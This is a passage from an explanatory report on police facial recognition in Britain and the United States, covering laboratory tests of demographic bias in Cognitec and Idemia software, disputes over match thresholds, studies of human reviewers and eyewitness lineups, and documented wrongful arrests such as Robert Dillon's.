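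No threshold can separate some pairs of people. The volunteers included identical twins, and comparisons between the two scored as high as true matches, although the software never mistook one for the other when both were in the gallery. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its false positive rates.

#### Who appears on the list

The rates above are grouped by the person in the probe image, who is not the person at risk in a retrospective search. That is the innocent person in the gallery, who usually but not always belongs to the same group. The laboratory therefore also examined who came first in the non-mated searches. These are its results as if each of the six groups had supplied an equal share of the probe images:

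| Wrong candidates ranked first, per 100 non-mated searches | No threshold | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 100 | 34 |
| Black women | 20 | 13 |
| White men | 13 | 1 |

The threshold reduced misidentification in both groups, but proportionally far more among White men. Black women were about one and a half times as likely as White men to be the top match without a threshold, and about nine times as likely with one. Fewer Black women appeared with the threshold, but someone looking only at the ratio might conclude that it made matters worse.

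Police do not search for all groups equally often. The laboratory repeated the calculation with probe images in the same proportions as recent arrests in England and Wales, about 1 percent Black women and 69 percent White men, while keeping the gallery balanced. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were then 9 percent of the wrong candidates, and White men's share rose to 29 percent from 4 percent with equal shares of probe images. The laboratory concludes that whom police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. If people appear too often among the wrong candidates because police search disproportionately for people who look like them, correcting the algorithm would not help them.

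### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned of the differences in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published them. According to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

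The policing inspectorate gives slightly different dates. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the inspectors found that the council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month.

The council acknowledged in its documents that the stricter setting greatly reduced the bias. But it also recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and complaints that a once effective tactic now produced results "of limited benefit". The forces had a serious argument, because every true match that the software drops may leave a burglary or a rape unsolved, and police are not supposed to arrest people based on the list alone. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test says that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each match,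 and that these safeguards reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

Pete Fussey, a professor who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, replied that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who hold forces to account, objected that the failures had been known for some time but nobody had told the communities affected (APCC, 2025). The commissioners accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

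The lack of reported wrongful arrests was weak reassurance. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026, and that Thames Valley Police later acknowledged in writing that bias in the software may have contributed to the arrest. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

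#### How many of the lost leads were right?

The fall from 56 to 14 percent alarmed the forces, but it doesn't measure how many of the lost results showed the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lost only about 8 percent of the correct matches. If the same had been true of police pictures, about 15 of every 100 searches would have found the right person at the lower threshold and 14 at the higher one. The other 41 searches that produced results at the lower threshold would have returned only strangers, and losing those results would have saved police work.

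But police pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's, and with poor pictures a strict threshold can also remove most of the true matches, as it did with the tiny mugshots described earlier. The forces may have lost many good leads. They could have checked by following up a sample of the searches that returned a candidate at the old threshold but none at the new one, and counting the correct matches. Without that count, the 42-point fall isn't evidence for either side.

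The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99 percent of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's results, police are probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, the software returned somebody in 38.5 percent of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, compared with 1.6 percent for White men. If the gap at the police setting is that large, the Home Office understates it by saying that the differences arise "in a limited set of circumstances".

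### Why do the rates differ?

Researchers and suppliers usually mention three possible reasons why some people are misidentified more often: the training data, the exposure of the pictures and the make-up of the gallery. The British test helps to assess these explanations, although the laboratory did not set out to explain the differences.

A network that sees few Black women in training may not learn to give different Black women dissimilar embeddings, so strangers from that group will later score too high against each other. NIST's 2019 report offers some support. Some algorithms from Asian developers lacked the large gap in false match rates between Asian and White faces that was common elsewhere, and those developers probably trained them on more Asian faces.

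Later Cognitec versions also fit this explanation. Biometric Update reports that the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors in NIST's test, fell from 1.9 percent for a 2018 version to 0.5 percent for one from 2024. But Cognitec had changed its training data and also completely replaced the part of the software that finds the face in a picture. To isolate the effect of training data, a researcher would have to train the same network several times, changing only the mix of faces.

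A camera that adjusts to a bright background can leave a dark face underexposed, with too little detail to tell it apart from others. Cuellar and colleagues found that low contrast and excess brightness could both increase false positives, so poor exposure is a plausible cause of more frequent misidentification. The British test included many pictures taken in uncontrolled light, and the laboratory did not report each group's rate separately for the evenly lit ones.

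Skin tone and lighting alone cannot easily explain the results, though. Black men and Black women posed under the same conditions, but the women's FPIR was about 25 times higher at a threshold of 0.80. The replacement software the Home Office has chosen also told all the volunteers apart in the same pictures, so the pictures must have contained enough detail. Exposure may matter much more in dark security camera footage.

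Drozdowski and colleagues showed that people have more potential lookalikes in a gallery that contains more photographs of their group. This cannot have caused the ethnic differences in the British test, because its gallery was balanced by ethnicity. It may have contributed to the difference by age. Only about a quarter of the gallery photographs showed people aged 40 or over, so older volunteers had fewer potential lookalikes of their own age. That could explain a severalfold difference, but hardly the roughly fiftyfold difference between people in their twenties and those over 42.

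The mix of people in a real police gallery may partly offset the algorithm's bias. In the figures the laboratory used, about 13 White women were arrested for every Black woman. If the Police National Database has the same proportions, and nearly all false matches occur within a group, the hundredfold gap between Black and White women would shrink to seven- or eightfold. This is a rough estimate from an uncertain starting figure, but it illustrates why nobody can apply the laboratory's ratios directly to searches of the national database.

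The evidence best supports the algorithm and its training as the main source of the ethnic differences in this test. When the laboratory changed the software but kept the people, pictures and gallery almost the same, most of the differences disappeared.

### Better software

The new software comes from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) used the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. The right person came first in all 3,513 mated searches, with scores between 3981 and 18922. In the non-mated searches, the best wrong candidate never scored above 3051. Any threshold between 3051 and 3981, such as 3500, gave every group a TPIR of 100 percent and an FPIR of zero.

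Differences returned when the laboratory moved the threshold outside this gap. At 7727, which is much too strict, the software found 98.3 percent of Asian men and 90.2 percent of Black women. At low thresholds it produced false positives, but it spread them much more evenly than Cognitec's software did. The table compares the two at settings with similar overall rates:

| FPIR | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2212 |
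|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Black women still had the highest rate, but it was about three times that of White women instead of about a hundred times.

NEC's software has also done well. The Metropolitan Police reported that the laboratory's 2023 test of it found no demographic variation in retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the live part of the test produced eight false positives at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62, with no statistically significant bias. Eight errors are too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs that the test was "a snapshot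 of a single version of a single system". The Cognitec results two years later confirmed that nobody could assume other police software was equally fair.

#### How far the perfect score goes

The Idemia result is strong evidence that large demographic differences are not inevitable. The test does not support the UK government's stronger claim that facial recognition could "effectively eliminate bias in identification in the near future", because it used good pictures and a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. The national database has about 100 times as many, so the highest scores for the wrong people will rise, and blurred pictures will lower the scores for the right people. The gap between the two ranges may then close. The laboratory also found the ideal thresholds from the results of the same test, so they might not work as well for new volunteers.

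The laboratory's definition of fairness is also generous. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if it performs the same for every group, if the difference has no real consequence for people, or if the difference is not statistically significant. But a test with few volunteers can easily miss a real difference. At an Idemia threshold of 2010, the FPIR was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for White women. The laboratory's test for differences among the six groups gave a p-value of 0.068, just above its limit of 0.05, so it did not count this variation as significant. With more volunteers, the same rates could well have been significant.

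The Home Office expected the Idemia software to be in use in 2026, but it was not yet in service in November. The Home Office now plans to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In the meantime, the Home Office and police chiefs have promised more training, reports to oversight bodies and equality assessments, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. These measures don't change the scores that the Cognitec software produces.

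The new software will not settle the argument over thresholds either. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that the police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If a strict setting again returns few candidates from poor pictures, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower one. A threshold of 2010 would bring them almost back to where they were, because Idemia's rate for Black women at that setting was 9.1 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for Cognitec's software at 0.80.

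## Do human reviewers and witnesses catch the errors?

Police forces that ask for a low threshold rely on people to reject the wrong candidates it lets through. If reviewers caught every one, it would hardly matter how many the software returned. A reviewer has the first chance to catch a mistake, when comparing the probe image with the candidate list. In many American cases, a witness has a second chance before an arrest, when looking at a photo lineup that includes the chosen candidate.

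Reviewers and witnesses both have to compare the faces of strangers, which is harder than most people expect. The average observer gets 10 to 30 percent of such comparisons wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, although a few people are almost always right and others barely do better than guessing. Doing it for a living doesn't seem to help much. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers accepted 14 percent of fraudulent photographs when the person was present, and were no more accurate than students. Burton, Dimmock and Salton (2026) report that police officers, bank tellers and supermarket cashiers also perform about as well as untrained students on average.

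### Choosing from a candidate list

Australian passport staff use face searches to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this work in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, an older version of the Cognitec software that British police use searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that no photograph matched.

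| Group | People tested | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. They would never pick an innocent person, but they would also never find a fraudster, so the score is a poor measure of how useful they would be. The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day in their jobs and still did no better than the untrained group. The officers' individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent, and years of service made no difference.

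The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, although they missed the right one about as often as everybody else. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for an innocent person on a candidate list. Seven examiners are too few to say much about examiners in general, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent explained the difference. They recommend testing staff and giving the work to those who do it well. A later study, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, used a similar task to look for the best way to select those people.

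White and colleagues also suggest halving an algorithm's benchmark accuracy to estimate how well it performs with a human reviewer. This rule is too simple. In their test, the applicant was on half of the lists, which is probably far more often than in police work. If matches are rare, reviewers may get used to rejecting everybody, which would protect innocent people but let more culprits through. The adult photographs were also nearly ten years apart on average, but they were passport photographs that had met strict quality rules, and police stills are usually much worse.

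#### Better software, harder lists

The people in this test made more mistakes than those in an older experiment, in which participants looked for a face among ten photographs taken on the same day and were wrong 30 percent of the time. Ageing between photographs explains part of the difference, but not the errors on lists without a photograph of the applicant. White and colleagues think the software found better lookalikes in its million photographs than researchers could find by hand in a small collection.

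One of their unexpected results fits this explanation. Participants were correct slightly more often with non-white applicants (52.3 percent) than with white ones (48.1 percent), although people usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to compare. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more potential lookalikes to choose from when the applicant was white.

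A better algorithm may have the same effect as a larger gallery. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists from older algorithms with lists from newer ones based on deep learning. According to a summary by Argueta and colleagues, the strangers on the newer lists were easier to mistake for the right person. With the newer lists, people picked the right person less often when that person was listed, and rejected the whole list less often when the person was missing.

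Police may still identify more culprits with the newer software. Suppose an old algorithm lists the right person in 80 of 100 mated searches, and a reviewer picks that person from 70 percent of those lists, making 56 correct identifications. If a new algorithm lists the right person in 98 searches and the reviewer succeeds with only 60 percent of those lists, the reviewer still makes about 59. Non-mated searches offer no such gain, because the right person isn't in the database and the reviewer only sees more convincing strangers.

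Longer candidate lists also lead to more errors. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested inexperienced people and Australian government employees who worked as facial reviewers. With lists of 100 photographs, both groups picked the wrong person more often, found the right one less often, took longer and felt less confident than with shorter lists. The researchers also tested the experienced reviewers with lists of 10 and 50. Correct answers tended to come quickly. When reviewers did not find the face at first, they seem to have kept looking and eventually guessed.

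Each list in the Williams case had 243 candidates. A shorter list would be easier to review, but it can leave out the right person. When Grother's old portrait ranked fifteenth, a list of ten would have missed it.

### When there is little to see

Merino and colleagues tested how well people match faces at low resolution. They showed 320 pairs of mugshots to 100 untrained students and university employees. One picture in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until the eyes were between 5 and 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it again. In half the pairs, both pictures showed the same man. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including different men whom software had scored as similar. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes".

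Certainty in the table is 100 percent for a plain yes or no, 50 for a "probably" and zero for "unsure". The last column gives ArcFace's accuracy on the same pairs.

| Pixels between the eyes | People's accuracy | People's certainty | ArcFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

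Accuracy fell much faster than certainty. It could drop below 50 percent because "unsure" apparently counted as a wrong answer, so the result in the last row is not necessarily worse than guessing. But a certainty of 70.7 percent means that people answered at least "probably" in at least 71 percent of cases, and only 36 percent of all answers were correct. When people did commit to an answer, they were therefore right about half the time at best, which is no better than guessing.

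ArcFace was far more accurate than the participants down to 10 pixels. The images were shrunken mugshots taken in good light, so a real security camera still with the same number of pixels would probably give worse results. At 5 pixels, the software matched 21 of the 32 pairs that showed different men and only 6 of the 32 that showed the same man. Cuellar and colleagues found fewer false matches at low resolution, but ArcFace's result looks more like Grother's example of a tiny picture with a high score. The people did slightly better than the software at 5 pixels, but neither did well enough to correct the other's mistakes.

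Experts' accuracy also depends on image quality. Merino and colleagues describe a test by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. Their accuracy fell from 94–99 percent with the best images to 45–54 percent with the worst.

### The case for experts

The best evidence for human review comes from *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). The study tested professional facial examiners, facial reviewers and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. All three groups did better than fingerprint examiners and students on 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people. The average error rate was over 30 percent for students and under 10 percent for the professional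 groups, according to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). Nine of the 87 professionals got the highest possible score.

The researchers then combined one examiner's answers with those of the leading algorithm. According to UNSW's edition of the same article, the result was perfect, better than either alone. People and software evidently made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. Noyes (2025) reported in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams did better than a comparison group even when one of the two faces wore a mask. The advantage of experts is fairly well established, although Burton and colleagues point out that examiners do not always beat novices and still make many mistakes.

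The perfect score does not show that a police search with a human reviewer is nearly perfect. The test had only 20 pairs, of which only eight could have produced a false match, so the error rate could still be noticeable. The examiner and the algorithm also judged every pair separately. In a police search, the reviewer sees only the faces that the algorithm ranked as most similar, so the algorithm's rating has already shaped the list and can't serve as a separate judgement. Police could use a second, different algorithm to rate the reviewer's choice, but Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police combine judgements in this way.

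People may also be better at correcting misses than false matches. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* explains that software may miss a match because of an injury, make-up or a mask, which a reviewer can see and allow for. When the software falsely matches two people, they probably share the features that a person would notice first. The paper suggests that the excellent results of human–algorithm teams came mainly from people finding matches that the software had missed. Those corrections would help to catch culprits but do little to protect an innocent lookalike.

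Few of the people who run searches are experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a report finding that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### When the software's answer comes first

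Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. A reviewer who opens a candidate list has already received a suggestion, often with a score beside it.

In an early experiment, described in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) asked people to compare pairs of faces while an on-screen label showed an invented algorithm's verdict. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 60 percent of the labels were correct, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent read "unresolved". People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it.

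*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* found the same effect when people thought the label came from another person. When police ask a colleague to confirm a match, the colleague may therefore be influenced by the first reviewer's choice if they already know it.

Help from software improves people's decisions on average. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people with this help were clearly more accurate than people without it, but consistently less accurate than the software alone. The people with help overruled many of the software's correct decisions and let many of its mistakes stand. This happened even when the software's only mistakes were on the easiest pairs of faces, which over 89 percent of unaided people got right.

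Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used the real output of a system that made no errors on their pictures. Nobody who saw the system's answers was as accurate as the system itself. People were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only a verdict, but those who saw only a verdict tended to answer "match" more often and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

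These two studies don't show that police should leave the decision to the software, because the participants were comparing two given faces, a task the software was good at. In a non-mated search without a threshold, the software's top candidate is always wrong, and only a person can reject it.

#### Scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka tried to reproduce the reviewer's task more closely. They recruited 149 American adults online and showed them pictures of robbers from real surveillance footage, each with three candidates. The researchers had chosen the candidates, who were presumably all innocent, from publicly available photographs, but presented them as found by a program.

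For one robber, each candidate came with a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the candidate's resemblance to the robber at 4.21 on average when the score was 98, 3.58 when it was 90 and 3.20 when it was 84. The faces were the same, so the difference in ratings came from the score alone. The score did not change whom people accused, as the 110 participants who picked somebody chose candidates with each score about equally often.

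For the other robber, the random information was biographical:

| What participants read about the candidate | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| Had committed similar crimes | 51.2% |
| Was in prison at the time of this crime | 26.2% |
| Had served in the military | 22.6% |

A criminal record that had nothing to do with the face therefore roughly doubled a candidate's chance of being picked. About a quarter of the picks went to a man who, according to the text beside his photograph, was in prison during the robbery. Many participants were probably not reading carefully, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen. The men were white in the first task and Black in the second, so the type of information may not be the only reason the results differed. The experiment is better evidence that a criminal record can lead to a wrong pick than that a high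 score can.

None of the participants was a professional reviewer, but there is some evidence that professionals are susceptible too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Stewart and Kukucka therefore recommend that software hide the scores and criminal records and shuffle the candidates, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. A second reviewer should check the result without knowing the first one's choice. They also suggest adding photographs of people who cannot be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one of them, the police learn that the reviewer can be wrong, which they could not learn from an ordinary candidate list.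 However, a ranking from good software is useful information, and without it a reviewer would have to work through a long list. Showing the ranking only after the reviewer has recorded a decision would keep most of the benefit.

### An experiment with witnesses

After a reviewer chooses a candidate, American police often put that person's photograph in a lineup with photographs of five people known to be innocent, called fillers. Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when the candidate is also innocent, in the same experiment that showed that large galleries contain closer lookalikes.

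The 104 participants, students at the University of Notre Dame, learned a man's face by studying one photograph of him and then sorting eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other men. They could not continue until they had sorted all eight correctly. After a one-minute break, they looked at a lineup of six photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man they remembered. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Each student did this for six men, and the researchers obtained results from 622 lineups.

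Some lineups included a new photograph of the man who represented the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger ArcFace found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. The five fillers for each man were the same in every lineup.

| Suspect in the lineup | Chose the culprit | Chose the lookalike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
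| The culprit | 54.9% | – | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | – | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | – | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photographs | – | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, the students picked the innocent lookalike in about one lineup in five, more than twice as often as with the smaller galleries. They picked somebody in 62.5 percent of these lineups, not significantly less often than in lineups that included the culprit (69.6 percent).

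Witnesses picked fillers more often in total, but there were five of them, and police would know at once that a witness who picked one was wrong. It is fairer to compare the lookalike with the average filler. In the lineups from the 500-photograph gallery, about 6 percent of witnesses picked the average filler and 8 percent picked the lookalike, so he was not much more likely to be picked than any one filler. With the largest gallery, the figures were about 8 percent for the average filler and 20 percent for the lookalike. The lineup no longer protected him, because he resembled the culprit much more than the fillers did.

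#### Confidence

Courts and detectives often treat a confident witness as a reliable one. Among students who picked somebody, average confidence was 7.46 when the culprit was present. When he was absent, it was 5.80 with the smallest gallery, 5.44 with the middle one and 6.18 with the largest. Confidence was therefore somewhat informative about whether the culprit was in the lineup.

Argueta and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Confidence was significantly higher with 24,000 photographs than with 5,000, but not significantly higher than with 500. The averages also include students who picked a filler, so they do not show how confident people were about the lookalike himself. Students who picked nobody were about equally confident across gallery sizes, with averages between 6.8 and 7.0.

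#### How far the result goes

The rise from 8 to 20 percent is unlikely to be due to chance in which students were selected. But the experiment used only eight target men, and only six appeared in the lineups from the largest gallery, so one or two unusually good lookalikes could have produced much of the increase. Wrong picks also did not increase between 500 and 5,000 photographs, so the experiment does not establish a steady relationship between gallery size and wrong picks.

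All the men in the photographs were African American, because the mugshot collection had more pictures of this group than of any other. The researchers recorded the students' gender but not their race, so they could not test whether students found it harder to recognise men of another race. Hairstyles misled many students, who sometimes rejected a picture of the right man because he had cut his hair.

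Real witnesses may do better or worse than the students. The students had several minutes to study a clear photograph and saw the lineup almost immediately, while a robbery victim may see a face for seconds and a lineup weeks later. But some students may have picked a face more readily because nobody would go to jail as a result.

The largest gallery in the experiment held 24,000 photographs, while Michigan's held 49 million. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be considerably stronger at that size, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The software chose the candidate in the experiment, whereas an examiner usually would in a real case. The researchers doubt that an examiner would help much, because the leading candidates from a large gallery all tend to look like the probe.

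### Why a lineup is not a second opinion

When a face search names a man and a witness then picks him from a lineup, the two pieces of evidence are not independent, because both can be wrong for the same reason. The software selected the man because he looks like the person in the picture, and the witness picks him because he looks like the person they remember.

Suppose a witness saw a thief drive off in an old green van. The police search the vehicle register, find a man who owns one and ask the witness whether his van looks like the one the thief drove. The man's only connection to the theft is that he owns such a van, and a yes adds very little to that, because the police would not have shown the witness any other kind.

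The lineup results give a rough idea of how much less a witness's pick proves when the suspect came from a search of a large gallery. Suppose police hold 100 lineups and the suspect is the culprit in half of them. At the students' rates, witnesses would correctly pick about 27 of the 50 culprits. If the other 50 suspects were lookalikes from the gallery of 500, witnesses would pick about 4 of them, and 87 percent of the suspects picked would be guilty. With lookalikes from the gallery of 24,000, witnesses would pick about 10, and the share would fall to 73 percent. If only 10 of the 100 suspects were guilty, the shares would be 43 percent with the smaller gallery and 23 percent with the larger. These figures are illustrations based on a small experiment, but a detective who gives a pick its usual weight after a search of a large gallery will overestimate the case against the suspect.

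A witness's pick is still some evidence, because witnesses in the experiment chose the culprit more often than they chose even the closest lookalike. A witness who was at the scene may also have seen more of the face than a poor still shows, and may reject a man whom the software and the reviewer both accepted. Asking a witness who has only watched the same video is much less useful.

Ahmed Abbasi, a researcher at Notre Dame, objects that people scrutinise facial recognition but overlook human fallibility, including that of eyewitnesses, which is less regulated (Lucy Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*). He is right that lineups were unreliable long before police had this software. The students failed to pick the culprit in 45 percent of the lineups that included him. But a suspect whom police find through a fingerprint or a tip-off usually doesn't look especially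 like the culprit, so an ordinary lineup may clear him if he is innocent. A face search removes much of that protection because it picks out the innocent person a witness is most likely to confuse with the culprit.

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that wants to ban police use of the technology, makes the same argument in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, citing several arrests that followed such lineups. After his department's third known wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief also acknowledged that going straight from a face search to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup".

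To corroborate a face match, police need evidence that does not depend on what the suspect looks like, such as phone records, fingerprints or stolen goods in the suspect's possession. American Psychological Association guidelines recommend that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. Argueta and colleagues ask whether a face search alone can provide those grounds, and under Indiana law it cannot.

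## What went wrong in the documented wrongful arrests?

In most of the known cases, police could have checked the name against evidence of this kind before making an arrest, and in several they already had that evidence. Nine arrests, eight in the United States and one in Britain, show how the checks failed. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits or from lawyers for those arrested, and courts have not ruled on most of these claims.

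### Robert Dillon, from a phone picture to a night in jail

The most detailed account concerns Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Police wrongly accused him of trying to lure a girl under twelve out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. He is suing them. His original complaint, the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), often quotes police records, but it is still his side's account.

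The incident happened on 2 November 2023. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video. The man's face in these photos was low-resolution, turned to one side and partly in shadow. The complaint alleges that police later searched with these photos, or others of no better quality, although they could have exported a frame from the video.

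A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported the result on 15 December. According to the investigator's notes, it was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, which does not mean a 93 percent probability that the match was correct. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores, and did not warn the investigator about the picture. Which software he used is also unclear. The original complaint named FACESNXT, the shared Florida system. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed a month later, no longer identifies the system that produced the score, and it drops the sheriff who runs FACESNXT as a defendant.

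The investigator called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls him saying he had the mugshot and the video in front of him and was convinced. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the investigator never compared the scar with the video and left the call out of his file.

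He did look for corroboration, and he found evidence both for and against Dillon. In January the restaurant's manager picked Dillon from a photo lineup and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had seen the man several times, which should have made her a better witness than most, though she had been busy during the incident and more than two months had passed. But she had also told the investigator that the man was a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon because he lived 300 miles away.

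Two days after the lineup, an analyst searched the county's licence plate reader data and found no record of Dillon's two vehicles around the day of the incident. That is weak evidence by itself, because he could have come in another car. The restaurant's records would probably have been more useful. The man police were looking for seems to have ordered online or through an app, so McDonald's may have had his name, phone number or payment card details, but the complaint alleges that police never asked for them.

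No one then worked on the case for six months. In July 2024 the investigator applied for a warrant, citing the 93 percent match and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, he left out the plate search, the phone call, the words "regular customer" and the distance to Dillon's home. The application described the man the manager had picked as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", as if police had two independent identifications. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

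A deputy in Dillon's home county arrested him on 26 August. When Dillon protested, the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages from an ordinary working day, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. They dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint says 69 days).

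In their responses, each agency left the decisive check to someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said that the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer came to him with only a facial recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACESNXT, called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false". It added that results "are never matches" and that officers must establish probable cause by independent means (WUSF, *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*, 2026).

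### Facts that a face does not show

In Robert Williams's case, there were warning signs in the search, including that the picture was poor and that his current licence photograph was on neither candidate list. After a photo lineup, Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. His lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the judge by omitting facts from the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. It also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time.

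Three years later the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking, again after a false match and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant and that Woodruff was detained for 11 hours.

In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. They also mention Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019 although he had full tattoo sleeves and the suspect did not.

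Face recognition software crops the picture to the face, so height, weight, pregnancy and tattooed arms cannot affect the score. That makes them a good check on a match, because they give an officer new information, whereas comparing the two faces again mostly repeats what the software has done. These features are not always decisive, since witnesses misjudge height and sleeves can cover tattoos. But a bad camera angle cannot explain an eight-inch difference in height or a pregnancy in its eighth month.

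### Suspects from another state

In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator for the bank sent a security camera picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma.

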